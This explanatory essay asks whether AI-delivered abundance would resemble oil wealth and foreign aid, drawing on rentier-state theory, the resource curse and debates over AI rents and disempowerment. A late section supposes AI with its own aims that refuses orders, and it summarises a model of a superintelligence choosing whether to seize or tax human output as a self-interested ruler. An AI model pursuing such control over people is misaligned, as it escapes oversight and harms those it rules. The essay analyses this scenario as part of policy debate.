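# How AI-Delivered Abundance Differs from Oil Wealth and Foreign Aid

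## What oil wealth, foreign aid and AI-delivered abundance are said to have in common

AI-delivered abundance is a high material standard of living that AI systems and machines produce almost entirely, with little human work. Nobody lives in such an economy yet, so people who want to guess what it would do to a society look at places where wealth has already arrived without most people working for it. They usually choose countries that live on oil, such as Kuwait, and countries that cannot run their governments without foreign aid. The question is whether a society that received nearly everything from machines would come to resemble them.

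Promises of abundance are now common in politics. At a White House event on AI in September 2026, Elon Musk predicted that superintelligence and humanoid robots would raise living standards around the world and bring an "age of abundance" (Hilotin 2026, *Elon Musk*). Economists have started to work on how the gains could be shared. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho 2026) sorts the main proposals for doing so if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) leaves many people without a job.

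Kuwait comes up often in these discussions. *Kuwait*, an essay from the Institute of Current World Affairs, uses the emirate to preview a world without work. In Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, the speaker Barnard values a Kuwaiti citizen's benefits at $33,000 to $60,000 a year, counting free healthcare and schooling, subsidised housing and a guaranteed government job. About 1.5 million citizens receive these benefits. A far larger population of migrants does much of the work, so even Kuwait is a world without work only for some of its residents.

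### Rent, and the states that live on it

The comparison rests on what economists call rent, which is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to bring that thing into use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract, including wages, equipment and a normal return for investors, and sells for $70. The other $60 is rent. If the price drops to $40, the rent drops to $30, although the work of pumping has not changed. Adam Smith made this point when he wrote that wages and profit are causes of a high or low price, while rent is an effect of it.

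The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, began from Smith's remark and arrived at a definition that specialists on the Middle East widely accept. A rentier state meets four conditions:

1. Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so the threshold is a matter of judgement.
2. The rent comes from outside the country.
3. Only a few people generate it, while the majority distribute it or spend it.
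4. The government is its main recipient.

Beblawi considered the foreign origin of the money crucial. Domestic landlords can grow rich only if others in the country produce something to pay them with, but external rent, which foreigners pay, can support a country that produces very little. Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran had already described states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments", and Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, notes that scholars credit Mahdavy with the modern meaning of "rentier state". Economists in the early twentieth century had used the term for European countries that lent money to foreign governments.

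Ross points out that the definition also covers many exporters of minerals other than oil, because mines yield rents, employ few people and pay much of their revenue to the state. It excludes countries that export crops, because most farm income goes to private growers and is spread among many more people.

According to Beblawi, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states of the 1980s but employed no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force. Iraq still fits this pattern. Daoud writes in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that crude oil makes up 97% of Iraq's exports and 90% of state income. The Iraqi government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays twice what private firms do, which Daoud considers a blunt way of handing out oil money.

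Beblawi believed that such income changes people as well as budgets, producing a "rentier mentality". In his account, it breaks the link between work and reward, so people come to see income as a matter of luck or position rather than, as elsewhere, the result of long effort and some risk. Most of his examples come from the Gulf. Civil servants saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Citizens took a share of the proceeds for lending their names to foreigners who could not legally do business on their own account. When the Kuwaiti government allotted every citizen shares in new companies, people who did not want the shares sold their right to buy them. Foreign workers' pay still depended on their work, but Beblawi thought the surrounding economy damaged their work ethic too. The examples are telling, but Beblawi introduced the mentality as an assumption and did not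 measure anyone's effort.

### The resource curse, and aid as another kind of rent

"Rentier state" describes how a government gets its money, while the "resource curse" is the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse growth, government or living standards than comparable countries. Scholars dispute how general the pattern is and what causes it.

Morrison (2009), in *What Can We Learn About the Management of Natural Resources*, grouped the proposed causes under three headings. The first is "Dutch disease", in which resource exports push up the value of the currency. This makes the country's other exports expensive abroad and imports cheap at home, so its factories and farms lose business. The second is volatility. Revenue rises and falls with world prices, so a government that spends as it earns will swing between spending booms and cuts. The third is political deterioration,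 meaning corruption, weaker accountability and less democracy. Morrison argued that all three depend on what the government does with the revenue. A competent government can invest the proceeds and save in good years for bad ones, and Morrison counted Botswana, Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that had avoided the worst effects.

If oil does its damage through the revenue it brings, then any large sum that a government gets from a source other than its taxpayers, including foreign aid, should have similar effects. The economist Paul Collier, whom Morrison quotes, calls both oil revenue and aid "sovereign rents", and Morrison found that researchers had linked aid to the same currency problem, volatility and political decay. Beblawi had already counted military and political aid among the external rents of Egypt, Jordan and Syria. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik 2017) describes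 aid to the region as a "geopolitical rent", a return on strategic location more than a response to need. In the decade before Malik wrote, net aid came to $43 a head in the Middle East and North Africa and $6 a head in South Asia, which has far more poor people.

Bräutigam (2000), in *Aid Dependence and Governance*, calls a country aid dependent only if its government cannot do much of its basic work, from maintenance to public services, without foreign money and expertise. Because this is hard to observe directly, Bräutigam used aid worth at least 10% of gross national product as a proxy. About 30 countries with more than a million people reached that level in 1997, and more than half of the countries above it in 1980 were still above it in 1997. Rehman Sobhan, a Bangladeshi critic of aid, defined dependence more harshly, as "a state of mind" in which recipients stop thinking for themselves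 and "relinquish control".

Bräutigam reports that aid-dependent governments tend to put less effort into collecting taxes, and that they account for the aid mainly to donors. Oil differs slightly in this respect, because oil buyers do not audit how a government spends its revenue. The wider case against aid is also far from settled, since *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* finds no negative association between aid and either democracy or economic freedom in Africa.

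### From untaxed revenue to a weaker public

Explanations of why a government would serve its people less well if it got its money elsewhere usually start with taxation. A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain for them, and historians of early modern England and France trace the demand for representation to the crown's attempts to raise revenue. A government with oil can avoid this bargain by taxing lightly or not at all. Daoud notes that taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5% of gross domestic product, against about 25% in advanced economies. Ross, who sets out the steps of the argument, also records a serious doubt about this one. The political scientist John Waterbury found plenty of revolts against heavy taxation in the history of the Middle East, but little evidence that taxpayers went on to demand democracy. If he is right, abolishing taxes there took away a source of leverage that people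 had rarely been able to use.

Governments can also use unearned revenue to buy loyalty. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the state buy land from notable families at prices that had little relation to market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the scheme. Government jobs and subsidies help win the loyalty of ordinary citizens. Some scholars add that rich governments use their money to keep independent groups from forming, so that merchants or professionals who might have pressed for rights remain clients of the state. Where governments can't buy loyalty, they can use the money to pay for force. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

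The argument about education has two versions, which are easily confused. The one Ross examines is about society. On this view, growth usually leads to democracy because it produces an educated public in specialised jobs, who can organise and whose skills give them bargaining power with elites. Growth from oil may not produce such a public.

Writers on AI focus instead on the state's incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a state that gets its tax revenue from AI will depend less on its citizens' abilities and so have less reason to cultivate them. It cites rentier states as an existing example. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". *Position* (2026) also uses the comparison with rentier states, to urge governments to tax AI soon, while they still have a motive to look after their people.

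Oil states fit the claim about schooling poorly. Kuwaitis go to school free of charge, and Beblawi judged the public services of the oil states usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Governments with a weaker incentive to educate people evidently still keep schools open, but the schools then depend on the ruler's goodwill, a different risk that would take longer to cause harm.

Ordinary people might still pay tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that once AI displaces human labour, consumption taxes may serve as the main source of revenue, and that governments may need to tax AGI systems themselves only later, when those systems absorb a growing share of resources. In the earlier stage, citizens would still pay tax when they bought things, using income they had not earned by working. The oil cases offer little evidence of how much bargaining power such payments would give them.

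### Three meanings of "corrosive"

Critics of unearned wealth often call it corrosive, by which they mean at least three different harms. Government may become less accountable to the people it rules, people may lose skills or the habit of effort, or they may stop shaping their own society because somebody else now makes the decisions that matter. One harm can happen without the others. For example, migrant workers in the Gulf keep their skills but have no political voice, while citizens of a sound democracy could in principle stop working altogether and still vote their government out.

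*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) makes a related distinction. It assesses eleven policies for an AGI economy, judging each one's effect on agency and democratic empowerment separately from its effect on welfare and resilience. A policy that keeps everyone comfortable could still score badly on agency and democratic empowerment.

The evidence differs from one harm to the next. Evidence on whether governments remain answerable comes from decades of comparisons between countries, such as Ross's study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The World Bank's *Aid and the resource curse* draws on this literature when it raises the fear that aid and mineral money "corrode" institutions, but the literature has little bearing on whether individuals grow idle. To learn about effort, researchers have to follow the people who receive the money. National productivity figures are a poor substitute.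 Productivity has been falling in the Gulf, but Daoud blames the practice of distributing rent through well-paid government jobs that involve little work. A person in such a job may be able to do a harder one.

The loss of control over one's own society is the hardest of these harms to measure, and much of the scholarly evidence on it is descriptive. Bräutigam, for example, describes donor agencies that substitute their own goals for missing national leadership and bring in foreign experts to run projects, but acknowledges that the data are too limited to prove that aid dependence works this way.

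### What past windfalls had that AI wealth may lack

Oil and aid reached their recipients under particular circumstances, and any of these may have caused some of the harm that critics attribute to unearned wealth as such. With AI, several of them may be absent:

- Foreigners paid for past windfalls, as buyers of oil or as taxpayers in donor countries, whereas machines at home could produce AI wealth.
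- Aid came from donors with interests of their own, such as keeping an ally in power or winning contracts for their own firms.
- The income could shrink or stop, as Egypt found around 2010 when its own consumption of oil overtook its production and ended its time as an exporter.
- Human officials and soldiers stood between the money and the public, and rulers needed their cooperation.
- Richer and more productive societies carried on elsewhere, and people in the recipient countries could measure their own lives against them.

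## The case that AI wealth would act like oil wealth, and more strongly

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, contains the most developed comparison between AI and oil states. It argues that AI wealth would be more dangerous than oil wealth because it would remove two constraints on rulers. The rulers of an oil state know that the wells will eventually run dry, and until then they need people to staff their offices and army. A government that lived on AI would face neither constraint. The series predicts that by default most people would end up poor as well as powerless.

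### Why governments and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other organisations with enough resources to shape other people's lives, look after people out of self-interest rather than kindness. People bring in revenue by paying taxes or earning profits for a firm. They also affect who stays in power, because they can vote or, where they cannot, revolt.

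Most governments tax many kinds of activity, so they take in more when their citizens produce more. This gives them a financial reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts reliable and provide a safety net for people who take risks. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms have given engineers free meals and done their laundry, which adds little to revenue but may keep them from leaving for a competitor.

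AI that could replace human labour would remove this motive. If an AI system does a job better and more cheaply than a person, employers have no reason to hire the person and governments gain nothing financially by training one. Drago and Laine therefore think AGI resembles coal or oil more than the steam engine or the computer. AGI takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who earn rent from it won't need other people for their revenue. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their systems.

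Some people reply that we will always want humans in certain jobs, such as teaching. The essays grant this, but point out that somebody still has to fund the school, and a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to do so. Others reply that companies need customers. Drago and Laine answer that companies could sell to each other and to governments, while their owners pursued projects such as colonising Mars. Much of the economy could eventually "run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

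Law and custom might still hold governments to their old duties. Drago and Laine accept that institutions change slowly, but expect incentives to win in the long run because states compete with each other. They borrow an example from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could monopolise the best weapons and dominate everyone else. Iron allowed rulers to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Similarly, a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind rivals that did not. The shift from bronze to iron shows that a technology can move power between classes, but it is a weak guide to how fast this would happen in a country with elections and courts. Governments today spend heavily on pensioners, who will never return to work but do vote, which suggests that the political motive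 for looking after people may matter more than the financial one.

### Why the outcome depends on threats to rulers

The best evidence that the political motive matters is a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them throughout this period came to power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

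Rent therefore allows a ruler to neglect the public but does not make neglect inevitable. Drago and Laine do not find Oman's example very reassuring, for three reasons. The ruler's financial incentives have not changed, a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later, and a government with advanced AI could detect most threats early and put down an uprising with drones. The third reason matters most, because if people could still threaten their rulers as Omanis once did, a government that didn't need its citizens financially might go on looking after them.

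That argument concerns autocracies. In a democracy, citizens can threaten to vote leaders out. Drago and Laine say less about how AI would weaken that threat, beyond observing that people without money struggle to make demands.

### States serve people because they depend on them

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a fuller account of how democracies could weaken, without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. It distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is the state's dependence on its people. States need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which pushes them towards policies that people will tolerate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

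The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly's work on European states and the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Those investments helped turn both countries into democracies after about two generations. Even routine government work depends on cooperation, since most people pay their taxes without being forced to and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law.

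If AI took over much of this work, elections could continue but decide less and less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Voters would still choose the politicians, but both groups might understand the resulting laws too poorly to challenge them. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would also lose less by cutting back their rights.

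The two works differ over the effect on living standards. Drago and Laine expect most people to lose their wages and receive little in return. In their best case, which they describe as a much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, everyone would live well, but people without capital could no longer hope to affect the wider world.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people live comfortably but steer an ever smaller part of the economy, and it treats this as a harm in itself. People keep their purchasing power, perhaps through shares or a basic income, and rapid growth could hide their loss of influence. This version of the argument is the most relevant to AI-delivered abundance because it predicts that people would lose control of their society even if the abundance reached them.

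Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften such a loss, but note that geopolitical tensions have risen recently even though the world has never been richer. They also think people should doubt the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power, however comfortable it is at the start.

### How redistribution moves the problem to the state

Governments could tax AI and pay the proceeds to everyone, but *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this remedy would shift the burden from the economy to the state. At present, money flows from working citizens to the government, which therefore needs them to be productive and cooperative. If the government lived on AI revenue and paid its citizens an income, it would need them less, while they would depend on it more.

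People who depend on state payments would also be easier to control. If a family received nine-tenths of its income from a monthly state payment, a government that wanted to discourage protest could delay the payment when family members took part, and they would have no wage to fall back on. Today the same family could join millions of others in threatening to strike. In the paper's terms, people would lose their economic influence over the state, which would gain economic leverage over them.

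How much leverage the payments gave a government would depend on the law. A payment is hard to use to pressure recipients if courts protect it and officials cannot adjust it for individuals. Many pensioners already live on state payments without becoming politically timid. But the governments that pay those pensions still depend on a working population. The argument concerns a government that does not, and no democracy has yet been in that position.

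### Whether an AI economy would meet Beblawi's conditions

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state allows a stricter test than general resemblance, even leaving aside its condition that the money come from abroad.

An AI economy would easily meet the condition that few people generate the income, because a fully automated economy would need even fewer workers than an oil industry does.

It is less clear that rents would predominate, because part of the income would only repay the people who built and financed the data centres. Drago and Laine still expect large rents, because they think every other business will have to buy from the AI companies and that land, energy and computing power will remain valuable. But if several companies sold equally good systems, competition would push prices down towards costs. The rent would then go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land,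 or buyers would pay less. Whether rents predominated would therefore depend on competition as well as technology.

The condition that the government be the main recipient of the income would not be met at first, because private companies own the leading AI systems and would receive the income themselves. Drago and Laine therefore call the AI companies the "new rentiers". The government would have to collect its revenue from a handful of firms, which would give those firms influence over it.

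Taxation or public ownership could change this, as Norway has shown with oil. According to Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues*, oil companies there pay the ordinary 22% company tax and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, for a combined rate of 78%. The state also owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and stakes in oil and gas fields, for which it pays its share of the costs. Of the NOK 656 billion that the state expected from petroleum in 2025, about 373 billion was to come from taxes and 239 billion from its stakes in fields and pipelines.

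If a government treated AI companies this way, it could soon become the main recipient of AI rents. Anyone who accepts both halves of the argument therefore faces a dilemma. A few owners will control the income if governments leave it with the companies, but governments that collect it come closer to being rentier states.

### The warning sign in a state's revenue

Drago and Laine suggest that we can tell the intelligence curse is taking hold when a state's sources of revenue start to look more like an oil state's than like the average for the OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Oil supplied about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

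Rich countries still rely largely on taxing their citizens' work, and the OECD average has hardly changed. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that corporate taxes made up 11.9% of tax revenue in 2023, compared with 23.7% for personal income tax and 25.5% for social security contributions. In 2024, personal income tax grew as a share of gross domestic product in 28 of the 36 countries with preliminary figures.

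The figure for Norway is also accurate. The state received about NOK 702 billion from petroleum in 2024, or 30% of the total revenue of NOK 2,324 billion reported in the Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2025* (2025).

The Saudi figure is out of date. Oil's share of revenue fell to 54.6% in 2025, according to the energy newsletter MEES, and was about 55% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ajel News' *Saudi budget revenue breakdown Q2 2026*.

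Saudi Arabia also shows how oil's share of government revenue can be a misleading sign. Oil revenue fell by 20% in 2025 because prices fell, while TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget deficit rises to $73bn* reports that other revenue grew by 1%. These figures imply that oil's share had been about 60% in 2024. The kingdom became less of an oil state by this measure only because the government had less oil money.

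Norway is a bigger difficulty because it has the revenue mix of an oil state but is also Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the curse. A high share of corporate tax can also have causes unrelated to automation, and many of the companies paying it employ plenty of people. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) reports that Colombia collected 32.4% of its tax from companies in 2023, compared with an average of 17.3% across 135 jurisdictions.

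A better sign would be a lasting fall in taxes on work while taxes on companies rose. Personal income tax has dropped from around 30% of OECD tax revenue in the 1980s, but nearly all of the fall came before 2007, long before AI could have caused it. The sign would also not appear if governments relied on consumption taxes, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Those governments could hand out AI income and collect some of it back when people spent it, so their accounts would look fairly normal even if their citizens earned nothing from work.

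### Two ways out, and why AI may narrow them

Drago and Laine believe that countries can break the resource curse in two ways. One is to have institutions strong enough to ensure the resource benefits the public. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, with a capable bureaucracy and little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

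Few countries resemble Norway, and 2024 was the 19th consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide. Drago and Laine think AI adds a problem of timing, because governments would have to strengthen their institutions just as the incentives that support those institutions were weakening, so they expect institutional reforms alone "won't be stable".

Masi and Ricciuti's finding is more encouraging than this suggests, since many rich countries are already well-established democracies. But Norway is an imperfect precedent for them. Drago and Laine credit its success to "excellent governance alone", yet Norwegians never stopped working or paying tax. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports that taxes and social contributions, excluding petroleum taxes, were just over 40% of the mainland economy in 2025. The Norwegian state has therefore always depended on its people, and nobody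 knows whether its institutions would have held up as well if it hadn't.

The other way out is to build an economy in which people remain productive. Saudi Arabia is attempting this through Vision 2030, a programme to develop private business. Drago and Laine think this is connected to the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women over the same period. Oil states have a motive to diversify because they expect their oil income to decline, but AI income might not. More fundamentally, a country that moves away from oil can train people for other work, but if AI can do nearly all work better than people can, there is little other work to train them for.

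Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive for as long as possible, and later to give everyone AI systems that act for them personally. In that later stage, people's economic power would come from the AI systems they controlled rather than their own work. That power might be less secure, since a government can confiscate an AI system more easily than a skill.

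## The case that AI wealth is too unlike oil or aid for the comparison to hold

Critics reject the comparison on two unrelated grounds. One is that oil is already in the ground, whereas somebody has to keep producing AI income, so nobody could settle into living on it. The other is that advanced AI may have aims of its own, which would make it more like the ruler who owns an oil field than like the field itself. These critics disagree about whether people would fare better or worse than in an oil state.

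### Why AI companies may never become rentiers

If a government leaves a barrel of oil in the ground this year, it can sell the barrel next year, perhaps at a lower price. AI models lose their value much faster because other developers keep releasing stronger or cheaper ones. Readers raised this objection when Drago first published the argument. A developer that lived off its income instead of investing it would soon lose its customers, so it has to put its earnings into the next model.

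Rent does not include necessary costs. Suppose a model cost $5 billion to develop and earns $8 billion after running costs. If the developer has to spend $10 billion on a successor to avoid losing all its customers, the extra $3 billion is part of the cost of staying in business rather than rent.

The industry's accounts have looked like this or worse. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* explains that a company can make money on every model and still lose money every year, because developing the next model costs more than the last one earned. To test whether models even cover their own costs, Epoch AI estimated the finances of OpenAI's GPT-5 from public reporting. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, it found that the model's four-month life was too short for OpenAI to recoup its research and development spending.

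AI companies' leads are also short. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam counted that the most capable model changed 14 times in 12 months, among four companies. Naam also sees no obvious network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it and have helped single companies dominate other markets.

But AI companies that lose money today could still earn rents later. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares them to Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices before it had to make a profit, and predicts that investors will demand wider margins once the AI companies go public. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that the companies' most likely route to lasting profit is to make it hard for customers to leave. A bank that had run its back office on one company's AI agents for five years could not switch as easily as a programmer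 trying out a new model.

The rent could also grow. The model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that AI earns a lasting rent of about an eighth of output. Wossnig thinks the rent is more likely to rise than to stay at that level, and that it could reach a quarter if AI owners gained more power over prices.

One version of the objection is that AI wealth would be worse for ordinary people than oil wealth, even if competition lasted. Companies that must reinvest everything to survive might want a smallholder's field for a data centre, whereas rentiers with more money than they can spend may leave it alone.

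### Who gains if competition keeps prices down

In the optimistic version of this case, competition would hold down AI companies' profits and leave most of the value with their customers. The economist Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that investors already expected this. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were then worth less than $1 trillion combined, which he took as a sign that markets did not expect them to make "untold profits". The chipmaker Nvidia, however, was worth about $4.5 trillion, so investors did expect someone in the industry to earn a great deal. Smith's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, also on Noahpinion, warns of extreme inequality if a few giants come to dominate.

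Prices offer some support for the optimists. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. In its comparison, a million output tokens (short pieces of text) cost $1.15 from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. The limit is evidently loose, since some customers paid more than 20 times as much for the stronger model.

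Users may already be keeping much of AI's value. The blogger stevenc81 examines a Stanford estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to its American users in *What AI is actually worth*. The researchers multiplied the average survey answer, $124.50 a month, by 115 million users. But the median answer was only $11.40, so a small number of enthusiasts may be getting much of the benefit.

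Railroads are a precedent for an industry enriching other people more than its investors. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic won't be the only company left* cites estimates that put the private return on American railroads in 1890 at 3.5% a year and the social return at 48%. Shippers, manufacturers and consumers gained, and so did landowners, because US farmland would have been worth 60% less without the railroads.

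Landowners could gain from AI in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Roon* (2026) endorses a prediction by Roon, a social media writer, that the public will capture almost all the benefits of superintelligence. Roon argues that AI systems can explain themselves and help people build more of them, so the ability to train powerful models will spread quickly. The post adds that it would help to relax limits on the supply of energy and land. This qualification is important because the spread of AI would leave the remaining rents with the owners of land and energy. Nobody produces land, so the comparison with oil would fit these owners fairly well.

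Cheap AI would not necessarily benefit workers either. Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* quotes and criticises an argument by the economist Justin Wolfers. He says that if competition pushes the price of AI down to its running cost, which he puts at zero, AI companies won't get rich and the gains will go to "either you or your boss", depending on policy. An employer that replaced its staff with cheap AI could keep the savings unless competitors forced it to cut prices.

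Public ownership could spread the gains more directly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway's oil fund as an example of a capable state turning concentrated rents into public assets, but accepts that petroleum rents are not AI rents. The remedy is harder to apply to AI because an oil field stays in Norway, while an AI company can move its intellectual property abroad and collect its licence fees there. Public ownership also conflicts with the other remedy, competition, because, as Wossnig points out, competition that shrinks the rent leaves the government with nothing to tax.

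Many countries would have no AI rent to share. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, observe that foreign oil companies paid governments for access to a resource, whereas AI companies offer to develop the resource for them. Oil is tied to its location, while AI companies present AI as something any country can "grow". A country that licensed its AI from abroad would be like an oil importer, paying rent to foreigners rather than receiving it.

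Unlike oil, AI could also make it cheaper for rulers to look after ordinary people. Oil money can pay for doctors but does not reduce the cost of treatment, whereas AI that did a doctor's work would. A few powerful people with a little goodwill might then be enough to provide that care. In an interview on the Limitless Podcast, Drago agreed that rulers who lose the incentive to look after people will not necessarily neglect them, but objected that people would be "relying a whole lot on goodwill".

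### Why it matters who did the producing

Some people apply the resource curse to computing power itself. They argue that decades of ever cheaper computing drew money and talent into software and away from fields such as biotechnology and materials science, much as an oil boom draws workers out of factories. Programmers could write wasteful software because next year's machines would run it anyway, and students learned to use ready-made tools instead of the fundamentals. (Wasteful software may simply be good economy, since programmers' time is scarce and computing power is not.)

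One objection to the comparison is that countries find oil by chance, while engineers made computers faster through deliberate research and investment. If the harm comes from wealth being unearned, computing power should not cause it. A possible reply is that any civilisation like ours would probably have pursued faster computers once it knew how to build them, which would make progress in computing almost as much a part of our circumstances as oil in the ground.

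A stronger reply is that most people who benefited did none of the work. A software company in 2005 did not design the processors that made its products run faster. Similarly, however hard AI developers had worked, a person who lived on AI income would have done no more to earn it than a Kuwaiti citizen does to earn a share of oil revenue. The objection is therefore relevant to whether AI companies could become rentiers, but has little bearing on whether unearned income weakens people's skills or effort.

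It also doesn't weaken the comparison with foreign aid. Taxpayers in donor countries work for the money they send, yet critics still blame aid for weakening the governments that receive it.

### If AI has aims of its own

All of this assumes that people own the AI systems and collect what they earn. Another reader of Drago's essay replied that AGI might instead be a powerful actor with its own nonhuman priorities and no interest in taking orders. Unlike oil, such a system could decide for itself how to use the wealth it produced. If AI systems controlled production, people would depend on them as subjects depend on a ruler, children on a guardian or poor countries on a donor. We could then learn little from how people have behaved when they owned oil.

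Drago answered that the claim was about incentives, and that AGI would put powerful actors in a position similar to that of an oil state's rulers whether or not it behaved like a resource. Drago also expected those actors to build AI that does what they ask, partly because companies that wanted power would be reluctant to buy a system that refused to help them gain it.

This answers the objection that AI is too clever to resemble oil, but only while a person or organisation gives the orders and receives the income. If AI systems took over both roles, there would be no human rentier whose incentives could change. Developers want obedient systems, but they may not succeed in building them.

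A similar logic might still apply to the AI system itself. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for people to punish or escape. It can seize everything people produce, or it can tax them and leave enough to make further work worthwhile. Call the first year's takings from seizure S and the yearly takings from taxation T. After a seizure people have less reason to work, so each later year yields only a smaller amount, s. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the system places on next year's income relative to this year's, it will choose taxation when

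δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S were 100, T were 40 and s were 10, the system would tax people as long as δ was at least two-thirds. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be that patient because it has no natural lifespan, and would therefore behave as a "rational autocrat".

But the result depends on people producing something worth taxing. Thompson argues that they would, because the AI system would gain by leaving simple tasks to people and saving its computing power for harder problems. In an economy of AI-delivered abundance, however, people produce almost nothing, so T would be close to zero. A purely self-interested AI ruler would then have no more reason to look after its subjects than an oil state's ruler has, and perhaps less.

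Drago and Laine's reasoning therefore still applies if AI is compared with a ruler, unless the AI system cares about people for their own sake. But the range of possible outcomes is wider than with a human ruler. Most human rulers are somewhat reluctant to let people die, even people who are of no use to them. An AI ruler might care far more than that or not at all, and even a caring one could affect the people it provided for in ways that oil money does not.

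### No world without AI to compare with

Even if AI wealth harmed a society, researchers might struggle to show it. They infer the resource curse by comparing oil states with countries with few natural resources, such as Japan and South Korea, which grew rich.

Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what good institutions achieve on their own. Many of the rentier states that failed were poor or badly governed before the money arrived. It is easier to keep people poor than to take away what they already have, such as a school their town relies on. Those states may therefore be a poor guide to how AI wealth would change today's rich democracies.

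If AI transformed every economy at about the same time, economists would have no unaffected countries to compare with the rest. If every country had struck oil in 1970, they could have compared 1990 with 1960, but they could not have separated the effects of oil from those of everything else that changed in between. Freedom was already declining worldwide before AGI, so if it kept declining afterwards, nobody could be sure that AI was responsible.

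Researchers could still compare countries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, or countries that own AI companies with those that pay foreign ones, a difference that Wossnig considers decisive for tax policy. They could learn which methods of sharing the income work best, but not whether people would have been better off without AI. The argument about cheap computing has the same limitation. If computers had improved more slowly, engineers might have invented more elegant methods, or there might just have been less progress.

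This limit on evidence applies equally to people who expect AI wealth to do no harm. It is separate from the question of how people would live with no richer society to look to.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could observe as the AI industry develops. Drago and Laine's term "rentiers" will fit the leading AI companies if one or two stay ahead for years while their margins widen, but it will not usefully describe them if they go on overtaking each other every few months and spending more than they earn. According to the OECD, the expected gains from AI depend largely on whether new companies can enter the market and users can switch cheaply, and regulators can check both. Regulators should also watch land and energy prices, because the owners of those resources may end up collecting the rent.

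Whether AI is more like a resource or a ruler depends on whether the most capable systems keep following instructions once they can disobey. In either case, it matters a great deal whether human work is still worth more than it costs to keep a person alive. If it is, even a selfish ruler, human or AI, will have a reason to keep people healthy and productive.

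## How far oil, aid and cash payments have in fact weakened accountability and effort

People on both sides of this argument tend to assume that oil and aid harmed the societies that received them. If the harm was small or occurred only under certain conditions, the comparison with AI is in doubt however AI differs from oil. Researchers have looked for the harm by comparing countries, running experiments with citizens and checking whether people who receive money work less.

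### What the comparison of countries found

Ross scored each country's political system from 0 for the most authoritarian to 10 for the most democratic. He then tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later, allowing for the country's income, past score, Muslim population and OECD membership. Higher fuel exports predicted a lower score. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exporters of other minerals also lost points, but exporters of food and other crops did not, which fits the rentier theory.

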